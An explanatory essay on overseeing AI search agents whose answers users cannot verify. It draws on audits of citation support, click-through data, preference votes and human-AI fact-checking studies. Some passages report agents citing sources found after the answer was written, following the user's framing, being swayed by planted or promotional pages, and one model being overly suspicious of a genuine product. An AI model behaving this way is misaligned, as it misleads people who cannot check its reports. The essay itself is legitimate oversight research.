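# Oversight of autonomous search agents whose answers users cannot verify

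## How a search agent works and what its user can check

A search agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans and runs its own searches, reads the results and writes an answer, often a report of several pages with links to its sources. Google released one, Deep Research, in December 2024, followed by OpenAI in February 2025 and Anthropic in April. Overseeing such an agent means finding out whether its answers should be relied on, and correcting the system when they should not. This is hardest when the user has no good way to tell whether an answer is right.

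Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the development from web search to search agents in *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*. A classic search engine crawls the web, indexes the pages and ranks them against a query. Chatbots built on large language models gave answers in full sentences, but from training data that stopped at some date. Developers then had the model run one search and write from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This method struggles when the right second search depends on the results of the first. A search agent reasons about the results and searches again.

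A hypothetical importer of children's night lights has four employees and no lawyer. It wants to sell in ten countries and asks a search agent for a report on the product rules in each: which safety standards apply, what the label must show, where to register, and which papers a shipment needs. The report makes 100 claims, ten per country. The rules change every month.

### One run, from question to report

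The agent's model first breaks the user's question into parts, here perhaps by country and then by topic. Some agents write out a whole plan at the start, while others plan one step at a time, writing out their reasoning before each search.

The agent then writes a query, which may be worded differently from the user's question. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), a study of four ChatGPT settings from version 5.2 to 5.5, describes a system that rewrites the user's question, retrieves candidate pages and selects some of them as references. Retrieval differed between settings, so the importer's question could lead to different pages depending on the setting chosen in the menu.

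The agent then reads its sources, but it may read very little of them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined how two commercial models each wrote 65 research reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked almost entirely from snippets, the short extracts that a search tool returns (median length 585 characters, or about a hundred words). It opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Each model wrote about two thirds of its reports without opening a page. A model that has seen only a hundred words of a regulation will probably miss an exception in the sixth paragraph.

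After each round the agent either searches again or stops. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) records this loop in open-source agents and gives it a notation. One round is a frame, f = (q, R, D), where q is the query, R the ranked list of documents returned and D the model's written reasoning. A whole run is a trace, T = ((f₀, f₁, …, f_N), a), where a is the answer. The loop ends when an error interrupts it or when the model writes an answer instead of another query, with no outside test of whether the evidence was enough.

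How long an agent goes on searching therefore depends largely on its training, and it varies considerably between agents. On the same 7,405 questions, a small version of the agent Search-R1 made 296 searches in total, answering nearly everything from memory, while a larger version made about 18,400. These models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the figures are of little use for predicting how ChatGPT or Claude behaves. Pezzuti and colleagues could not include commercial agents because those products do not expose the intermediate data.

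Last, the model writes its text and attaches links to some of the sentences. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. A typical Asta report of 1,500 to 4,000 words drew on about 249 retrieved passages and had a median of 74 to 78 citations. In Pezzuti's notation, the user sees the original question and the answer, *a*, but mostly does not see the frames in between, where the agent made its choices.

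### What the ranked list left to the user

With a ranked list, the importer would have seen a ministry's page, a law firm's blog post from 2021 and a seller of compliance certificates, and would have had to choose among them. Choosing is tedious, but it is also a check, because the reader notices the blog post's date and the seller's commercial interest. Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Digital Search* that older search systems could get by with loose quality control because users inspected links, compared sources and caught mistakes themselves. When an agent does the comparing, the user no longer sees the options.

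*Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (Liu, Arguello et al., 2026) describes an old division of labour in which the system located sources and people evaluated and connected them. Two of the workshop's speakers said that AI synthesis hides how a system judged its sources, how it handled conflicting evidence and what it left out.

Ranked lists also hid things from users, and firms paid for places on them. The importer who read five results knew nothing about the sixth. But users could still judge the pages the list showed them.

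### Some terms

A claim is one statement in an answer that could be true or false, such as "this country requires the warning label in its own language". A claim has support when its cited source states it. Support does not make a claim true, because the source may be wrong or out of date.

Precision is the share of a system's results that a judge marks as correct or relevant. If 90 of the importer's 100 claims are correct, precision is 90%. Recall is the number of correct or relevant items the system returned, divided by the number that exist. If the ten countries impose 150 duties on night lights and the 90 correct claims cover 90 of them, recall is 90/150, or 60%. The importer can count the 100 claims but cannot count the 150 duties.

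Developers can score a system against an answer key, a stored set of answers or relevance labels. Where no key exists, they often use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answer. Either can supply the reward, a number that rates an agent's behaviour and that training pushes the agent to increase. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided.

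### Four reasons why an answer resists checking

Sometimes the user lacks the skill to check a claim. The importer can open the regulation behind it, but the text may put a duty on whoever "places the product on the market", and the importer does not know whether that means the factory, the importer or the shop. A trade lawyer might settle this in minutes. Jiwoo Seo, a librarian who spoke at the workshop that Liu and colleagues report on, made the general point that generative AI lowers the barrier to entry for academic search but raises the barrier for verification.

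In other cases the user could check the answer, but checking would take more time than the answer is worth. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of over 200,000 queries and found that Asta's report-writing tool takes a median of 129 seconds to respond. Looking up 75 citations at three minutes each would take nearly four hours, while the median session with the tool lasts eight minutes.

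A claim is worth checking when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the check uncovers an error, L is the loss that finding the error would avert, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs the importer €10 of working time and p is 2%. If an error in the claim would mean reprinting €300 worth of labels, p × L is €6 and the check isn't worth making. If an error would leave a €20,000 shipment stuck in port, p × L is €400 and the check is well worth making. The importer may therefore need to check only a few lines of the report. But the importer doesn't know p, and the obvious way to estimate it is to check a good number of claims. The firm can't check everything either, because, as Rothschild and colleagues write, "if each decision requires inspection, the efficiency gains of delegation disappear".

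The user also cannot see what the agent did not find. Suppose all ten claims about one country are correct, but the report omits that importers there must join a packaging-waste register. Checking those claims would not reveal the omission. The citations help little, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), drawing on earlier audits of AI search, warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved. Even a complete record would list only the pages that the agent's queries brought up. To discover the missing duty, someone has to run a new search or already know the country's law.

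Finally, the truth may be unsettled. For example, a parliament may have passed a new limit on a chemical in plastics, but the regulator has not published the test method, and two laboratories disagree about whether the night light would pass. No expert could then verify an unqualified claim that the product complies. The best available answer is that compliance is uncertain, but a user who wanted a yes or no may prefer a worse answer that gives one. The monthly changes create a milder form of this problem, because a claim can be correct on the day of the report while it is still unknown whether it will be correct when the goods arrive.

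### Users who could check and do not

All four are reasons why a person cannot check an answer, or would be unwise to. Many people who could easily check do not, which is a different problem. A better interface or a warning might help them, but would not help someone who cannot read the law.

The best measurements of how often people open cited sources come from browsing records. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The 1% figure is probably a little low because the study counted only the first three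 cited links. The study was observational, but a field experiment with more than 1,000 users, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen), also found that AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary results, by around 39.8%.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reports that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain many messages. In July 2025, 1.3% of ChatGPT messages led to an outside site.

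People report clicking through more often than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, a third of respondents said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers. In its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 42% of those who used chatbots for news said they always or often click through to news sources, according to Press Gazette. The report also gives a figure of 4%, but that is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Some of the gap between 42% and the browsing data arises because the survey figure covers the habits of news readers, while the browsing data covers single visits by all users. I think people also overstate how often they click through.

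 Some is probably flattery, and the Reuters Institute itself warns that respondents tend to give socially desirable answers.

Few clicks don't necessarily mean that users are careless, since some answers, such as a museum's opening hours, hardly need checking. A small study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), is more telling because it asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The instructions did not mention the references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

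Users may check sources somewhat more as they gain experience. Haddad and colleagues found that users clicked on the evidence behind a claim at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first, but these people were using a scholarly tool and presumably care about sources more than most. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a UK survey for a publishers' association, which has an interest in the matter. Almost 40% of daily users of Google's AI Mode finished their search inside it, compared with around a quarter of those who used it about once a month. None of these studies followed people with €20,000 at stake, and the importer might well be more careful.

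### Credence goods

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good (the term is unrelated to search engines) before paying, as with the colour of a shirt. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner of a car that runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part.

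Answers from a search agent fall into all three classes, depending on the question.

| Question | When the asker can judge the answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the customs authority's application form? | At once, by opening the link | Search good |
| Why does this spreadsheet formula give an error? | On trying the suggested fix | Experience good |
| Which of these hotels is quiet at night? | After a night there | Experience good |
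| Which treatment has the better evidence for my illness? | Often never, since one recovery proves little | Credence good |
| Which product rules apply to us in ten countries? | Often never, unless an inspector objects | Credence good |

The class an answer falls into depends on who is asking as well as on the question. Many lines of the importer's report are close to search goods for a trade lawyer, who can check them herself.

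Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, treat AI systems as a "market for lemons", a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. They note that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after use. In their simulated market, however, buyers do observe quality after use but cannot apply what they learn to their next purchase. The importer is worse off than those buyers. A seized shipment would expose one wrong claim, but the firm would learn very little from a year without trouble, because inspectors open few containers and the firm can unknowingly break a rule for years before anyone notices.

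## What a citation shows and what it leaves open

Most claims in the importer's report end in a link. By opening it, the importer can find out whether the claim has support. A firm about to ship goods needs more than that. It needs the claims to be true, the answer to be complete and the sources to be trustworthy. An answer can have any one of these four properties and still lack another, as four lines from the report illustrate. (The rules in them are invented.)

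One line gives the deadline for registering as 30 days after the first sale and links to a ministry page with the same deadline. Last spring the country's parliament moved the deadline to before the first sale, but nobody has updated the page, so it supports a claim that is now false.

For another country, the report correctly states that the label must show the importer's name and postal address, but leaves out that it must also show a batch number.

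A third line correctly lists the four documents that a shipment needs. Its link leads to a firm that sells certificates of compliance and copied the list from an old forum post. The importer has no good reason to rely on the list, since the firm would profit from adding a fifth document.

According to the last line, lamps under five watts are exempt from testing. The line links to the regulation on the government's site, which is a trustworthy source, but the regulation contains no such exemption.

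Opening the links would expose the invented exemption and might make the importer wary of the certificate seller, but it would not expose the old deadline or the missing batch number. Most audits nevertheless measure support, because it is the easiest of the four. The auditor already has the claim and the page, and a judge model can compare thousands of such pairs. Measuring truth requires someone who knows the right answer, and measuring completeness requires someone to list in advance what a good answer would contain.

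### How often the cited pages back the claims

The broadest audit so far looked at Google's AI Overviews, which are much shorter than a search agent's report but cite sources in a similar way. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 7,583 of them. A judge model split these overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

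The cited pages supported about 89% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim (the audit labels these "omitted", meaning omitted from the sources). For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II crew as orbiting the Moon, but its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

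Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, but that is more than the 11% failure rate for individual claims would suggest. An overview contains about 13 claims, so if the failures were spread at random, only about a quarter of overviews would have none. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some overviews, and a reader who finds one unsupported claim has reason to suspect the others in the same answer.

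The 11% is probably too high for the claims that the audit checked. The researchers could not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the overview and the crawler's visit to the page. In WashU (2026), the university's summary of the audit, the team calls the 11% an upper limit. But the step that split the overviews into claims missed about one fact in six, and nobody knows how many of those facts the cited pages support.

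The audit also found that a source's quality was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim. The invented exemption in the importer's case, which was linked to a real regulation, is therefore an ordinary kind of failure.

Xu and colleagues did not test whether the claims were true. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested the accuracy of Google's AI overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions with known answers. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times's article, the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time by February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

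As the overviews became more accurate, they also became harder to check. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess for both correctness and support, 39% were correct and fully supported, while 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. The Times gave the share of correct answers lacking full support as 37% in October and 56% in February. According to Webb, these figures are shares of all answers to 158 questions from both rounds. Among correct answers alone, the shares are about 42% and 60%.

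Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Wrong entries in the answer key could shift the 91%, but probably not by much, since Gemini models score within about three points on a fact-checked version of the test, according to Webb. They hardly affect the finding about support, which comes from comparing the overview with its links, not with the key. The objection about unrealistic questions is stronger, because Xu and colleagues found much more support when they used searches that were popular at the time.

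The Times's examples show that a link does not guarantee a correct answer. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the right page, a hall of fame's member list that included the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

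In a third audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions for which physicians had written grading rubrics. They estimate that 57% of the cited statements had support, and a fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped its head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

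| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | Checked against | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, March to April 2026 | Full text of cited pages | 89% |
| Webb, for Oumi | Hard factual questions, February 2026 | Only the passages the links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Text of cited pages | 57% (estimate) |

These rates are too far apart to average. Oumi's rate is low partly because Oumi compared claims only with the linked passage, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page counted as a failure. The choice of judge model also affects the rate. Agnoli and colleagues corrected their raw figure upwards because, on a sample of 100 health statements, their judge model found support for 54% and human coders for 67%. Their questions were also long and difficult, while Xu and colleagues audited health searches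 that were trending that spring, where 95% of claims had support. The importer's questions are closer to the difficult kind.

### DeepTRACE and the scoring of research reports

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed method for scoring reports longer than AI Overviews in *DeepTRACE*. They put 303 questions to nine systems, including the deep research modes of OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and You.com. Of the questions, 168 were about public debates and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

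The method first splits an answer into statements, then fills in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation grid C has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source. The support grid F has a 1 wherever the source really backs the statement, according to a judge model that reads every source against every statement. Here are both grids laid over each other for four claims from the importer's report:

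| Claim | Regulation | Ministry guide | Certificate seller's blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label needs the importer's address | cited, backs it | backs it | |
| The plug must pass a pull test | backs it | | cited |
| Keep the declaration for ten years | backs it | cited, backs it | cited |
| Small importers need not register | | | |

*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that point to a source which backs the claim, or Σ(C × F) / ΣC, with C and F multiplied cell by cell. Here that is 2 of 4, or 50%. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of the available support that the answer cites, or Σ(C × F) / ΣF, here 2 of 5, or 40%. The share of *unsupported statements* is the share of rows without any backing, here 1 of 4. In the pull test row, the regulation backs the claim and the agent had it, but the link goes to the blog. An importer who checked the link would find no support there and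 might reject a well-supported claim.

The other scores include how many listed sources the answer never cites and whether an answer to a debate question gives arguments for only one side.

OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research did best in August 2025. Of its relevant statements, 12.5% had no support in any listed source, and 79% of its citations were accurate. The unsupported share was 54% for Gemini, 75% for You.com, 90% for Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. Listing more sources did not help. You.com's mode listed 57 per answer but cited only a third of them.

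These numbers need some caution. Every one of these products has changed since, and the judge model's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 on 100 checks). Perplexity's scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its averages imply three or four accurate citations per answer but almost no supported relevant statements, which is possible only if the accurate citations were mostly attached to sentences the judge had marked as irrelevant. The ranking of the top products is more believable than the exact lowest score.

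### Citations found after the answer

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relation between how well an answer was supported and how accurate it was. They had expected better-supported answers to be more accurate, as they should be if an agent builds its answer from its sources. Across thousands of overviews, the rank correlation between support and the physicians' scores was 0.01, and overviews that cited nothing scored as well as the others (40.4% against 39.2%). On short questions there was a weak relation, at 0.06.

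They offer several explanations, and more than one may be true. The web pages may be out of date or contradict medical consensus. Gemini may answer mostly from its training data rather than from the pages. Or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Their data cannot show which of these are correct.

There is some direct evidence that models fit sources to sentences they have already written. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) pasted four words matching a claim into an otherwise unrelated passage and measured how often the model's citation moved to that passage. This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three question sets, 2.9% on a fourth, and 10.7% overall. Agents trained to search, including Search-R1, did it about as often as the model they were built on, so the behavior was present before search training and remained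 afterward. These were open research models, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for commercial products. The test also detects only citations that follow matching words, and models may fit sources to finished sentences in other ways.

A citation found afterwards can still be perfectly good. Lawyers often know a rule by heart and look up the paragraph later. The trouble starts when the system looks only for agreement, because then finding support says less about whether the claim is true. How much less follows from Bayes' rule:

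odds that a claim is true, given support = odds beforehand × P(support if true) / P(support if false)

Suppose that 80% of the importer's claims are true, which makes the odds 4 to 1. If 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones have support, support multiplies the odds by 3, and a claim with support is 92% likely to be true. Now suppose the agent searches for a matching page after writing each claim, and finds one for 95% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. Support then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and the probability rises from 80% to 83%. The second report would look better because more of its links check out, but those links would be much weaker evidence that its claims are true.

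### Old pages, one-sided pages and pages written to be cited

That 80% depends on the web as well as on the agent. The more pages contain a false claim, the easier it is for the agent to find one of those pages.

Some of those pages were once correct but are now out of date. An answer that repeats the ministry's old deadline will pass every test of support until someone edits the page, and the error can be found only by searching beyond it. The cited pages also don't always make their age clear. Agnoli and colleagues found that ordinary search results were slightly better than the pages cited in overviews at showing when they were written and updated.

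One-sided selection is harder to notice, because each source may be accurate. DeepTRACE's debate questions are deliberately slanted, such as one asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. On these questions, between 55% and 95% of deep research answers gave arguments on one side only. When GPT-5's deep research was given two opposite framings of the same debate, it agreed with the framing it was given each time. Sources could have supported every sentence in both answers. An importer who asks "why is our lamp exempt?" may likewise get only the arguments for exemption.

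Some people publish pages in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added one unreliable page to otherwise real search results in 300 test cases with 17 models. Most of the systems let the page influence their answers, and misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage. A judge model rated answers written with the bad page about as helpful as those written without it, so the user would have had no warning from the answer itself. Telling the model to beware of unreliable sites helped little, while filtering the results with a second model cut the failures by about half.

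GPT-5, however, went wrong in only 5% of cases when it could choose its own searches. An older, smaller model went wrong in 90% of cases with a single search and in 57% when it searched in several rounds. Searching again gives an agent the chance to find a page that contradicts what it found earlier.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among 13 models tested with manipulated pages that promoted a product or service. The agents recommended the promoted product or service in between 0% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash). In a side test about add-ons for agent software, however, the same Claude model dismissed a genuine product in eight of ten cases that involved no manipulation. Users who cannot verify answers will also not notice when an agent is too suspicious.

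Chen and colleagues also found that several seemingly independent pages were more persuasive than one page repeated several times. Sensible readers respond the same way, and the usual advice is to compare an answer with a second source. But agreement between pages is evidence only if they did not get the claim from the same source.

Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes a case where an answer's citations probably traced back to a single invented claim. The search marketer Lily Ray asked Perplexity for news in her field and read about a September 2025 "Perspectives" update to Google's ranking that never happened. Both citations led to AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray's theory is that one AI-written article invented the update and other sites copied it automatically, so that it soon had enough citations to pass for a fact. She noticed the error because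 she knew the subject. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were still describing the update as real.

Letting the machine select sources may make this worse. Potthast (2025), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, reports that language models favour AI-written pages over human-written ones when retrieving sources.

The BBC ran a similar test with a harmless invented story. Google told the BBC that the problem arises with "data voids", topics with very little coverage on the web, and that few people search for such things. That is a fair defence of a general search engine, but it does not help the importer much. The labelling rules for night lights in a small country are such a topic, with perhaps one official page in a foreign language and a dozen blog posts by people with something to sell.

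### What an answer leaves out

The physicians' rubrics made it possible to measure omission because they listed what a good answer should contain before anyone had seen the overview. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. The completeness score is somewhat harsh, since the rubrics were meant for chatbot answers and an overview averages 283 words, but a patient who reads a short overview still misses the caveats it leaves out.

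A user without such a list cannot do the same. In the case of the missing packaging-waste register, the agent could have written the same claims with the same links even if the country had no packaging law, so checking them cannot reveal the gap.

Reading whole sources can uncover some omissions that checking individual sentences cannot. For example, a cited page may mention the packaging law in a paragraph below the one the agent used.

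Traditional lists of search results sometimes happened to show users evidence that contradicted an answer. The Times describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to Google's overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but directly below it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding that death. Without the list of results, he would have seen only the denial.

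Potthast argues that a citation makes a statement verifiable, but that it often remains unclear which sources were passed over for the cited one. It might help if agents published a log of the sources they discarded. Agnoli and colleagues give some idea of how much is left out. For their health questions, 56% of the top five ordinary results did not appear among the overview's citations, and the overviews relied more on commercial health sites than the ordinary results did.

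How much a log would reveal depends on where the omission happened. It cannot help if the agent never searched for packaging rules. If the agent read the packaging law and left it out of the report, or saw it in a list of results and never opened it, the log would contain the law's title. A trade lawyer skimming the log might spot it, but the importer probably would not. A run with 60 searches and ten results each leaves 600 entries, and people who rarely open the links in an answer will not read that many more. A long log might even do harm, since Narayanan Venkit and colleagues warn that lists of uncited sources create a false impression of validation, and a log of everything the agent discarded would be a much longer list of uncited sources.

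A shorter log would be more useful to the importer. The entries that matter most are discarded pages that contradict a claim in the report, such as a news item about the new registration deadline. An agent could list these beside the claim, but it would first have to recognise the contradiction, and an agent that has opened hardly any of its sources will often not have read enough to do so. Auditors could use the full log, for instance to compare what an agent discarded with what an ordinary search ranks highly. For now they mostly can't, because the companies behind commercial agents don't share these data.

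## How well people judge answers, alone and with AI help

Because the companies keep those logs private, outsiders usually have only the answer and readers' reactions to it. A product can easily collect reactions by showing two answers side by side and asking which is better, and developers use these votes to compare and train models. How well a vote measures an answer's quality depends on what the voter was able to judge.

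### What a vote for an answer shows

On the website Search Arena, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and picks the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes there in seven weeks. To find out which features of an answer win votes, they used a Bradley-Terry model, which treats each vote as a contest between two strengths:

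log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (how much more of the feature A has)

A positive β means that answers with more of a feature win more often than the strength of the two systems would predict. β was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. On the usual logistic scale, a β of 0.209 turns an even contest into roughly 55 to 45 in favor of an answer with clearly more citations.

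The researchers then had a language model open the pages cited in about 800 conversations and sort the links by whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Supporting links had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant links 0.27, so voters rewarded irrelevant links almost as much as supporting ones. Links that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and the votes were not random. Three expert annotators judged 100 of the same pairs and agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues decline to treat the winning answer as the correct one, since only the person who asked knows what they wanted. For a question about where to eat in Lisbon, the asker's preference may be enough to judge the answer, but the importer's vote would mostly show that the report looked thorough.

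Voters who know the subject behave differently. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, supporting citations won votes (0.155) and irrelevant ones lost them. Length counted for less than half as much as on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, holding length and content constant. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one that spread its citations over more sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list.

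The two sites have different questions as well as different voters, so the voters may not explain all of the difference between them. The effects among researchers are also small. Still, people probably reward relevant citations when they can tell which ones are relevant. Replacing the voters with judge models doesn't solve the problem of telling which citations are relevant. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested could not open the sources, and they favoured varied citations more than the researchers did. An answer with more varied citations was 5 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to win with the models, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers.

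### Deferring to a system that seems to know more

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge AI answers when they have time to investigate. They paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-way questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. The researchers told them that the AI was correct most of the time, but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

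After about 16 hours of research each, the participants were right 74% of the time. They would have done at least as well by accepting the AI's answers without any research. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' explanations show how the two combine. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote, about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

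Finding no contradiction to a claim is very weak evidence that it is true when the searcher would probably have missed one. Suppose the importer thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true, or odds of 3 to 1. Twenty minutes of reading turns up no contradiction for 95% of true claims, and also for 85% of false ones, because the importer doesn't know where to look. Finding none then raises the odds only to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. People who feel much surer than that after an evening of research are treating their effort as evidence.

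Half of the participants also got a list of suggested research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them test its answer, but the list did not help. They were right 73% of the time, and in the first of the two recruitment waves they did slightly worse than those without the list. Experts who reviewed the lists for questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

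Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment that had seemed to show successful oversight, because people chatting with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. On the factual questions, people did best when they did not talk to the model at all, and the odds of a correct answer were lower with each further exchange. People probably answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

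That strategy can produce high scores. If a trade lawyer is certain of 30 answers out of 100, and the AI is right on 75% of the rest, together they get 82.5. But she has caught none of the AI's errors in the 70 answers she could not judge. As questions become harder, she is certain of fewer answers, and the pair's score approaches the AI's own. The importer is certain of almost no answers to begin with.

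The study doesn't show that research is useless, because it used an old model, asked only two-choice questions, and tested laypeople in difficult fields. When the answer is on an official page, 20 minutes of research may be plenty.

### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

People and AI systems make different mistakes, so dividing the checking between them could work better than having one person check everything. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as correct.

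The researchers built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for each, selects verbatim quotes, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority, from 0.5 to 1.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters, 475 people from a website for paid study participants, were individually right on 75.1%. The majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%, still below the AI, so these figures seem to give no reason to involve people.

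The AI was much weaker where its runs disagreed, however. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, it was right on only 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. So the researchers set a routing threshold at 0.62, accepted the AI's verdict above it and gave everything else to people. The gain follows from a short sum:

accuracy of the mix = AI's accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

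Here that is 87.7 + 14.6% × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 89.3%. With a higher threshold, people also get sentences that the AI judges better, and with a lower one the AI keeps sentences it should have handed over. The researchers picked 0.62 because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller. But the mix beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74.

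They then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was bad at. They compared ten groups of about 72 raters. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, chosen from its search results, its selected quotes (the "evidence"), its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

Showing people the search results with the evidence was the only help that clearly improved accuracy. The table compares people who saw these results with the unaided group and with a group that also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.

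| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. They did about 15 points better on the 60% of sentences that the AI had judged correctly and about 16 points worse on the others, so the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The loss on the misjudged sentences is over-reliance, since the raters would have done better there without the AI. Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw the verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning, but the verdict alone did no significant harm.

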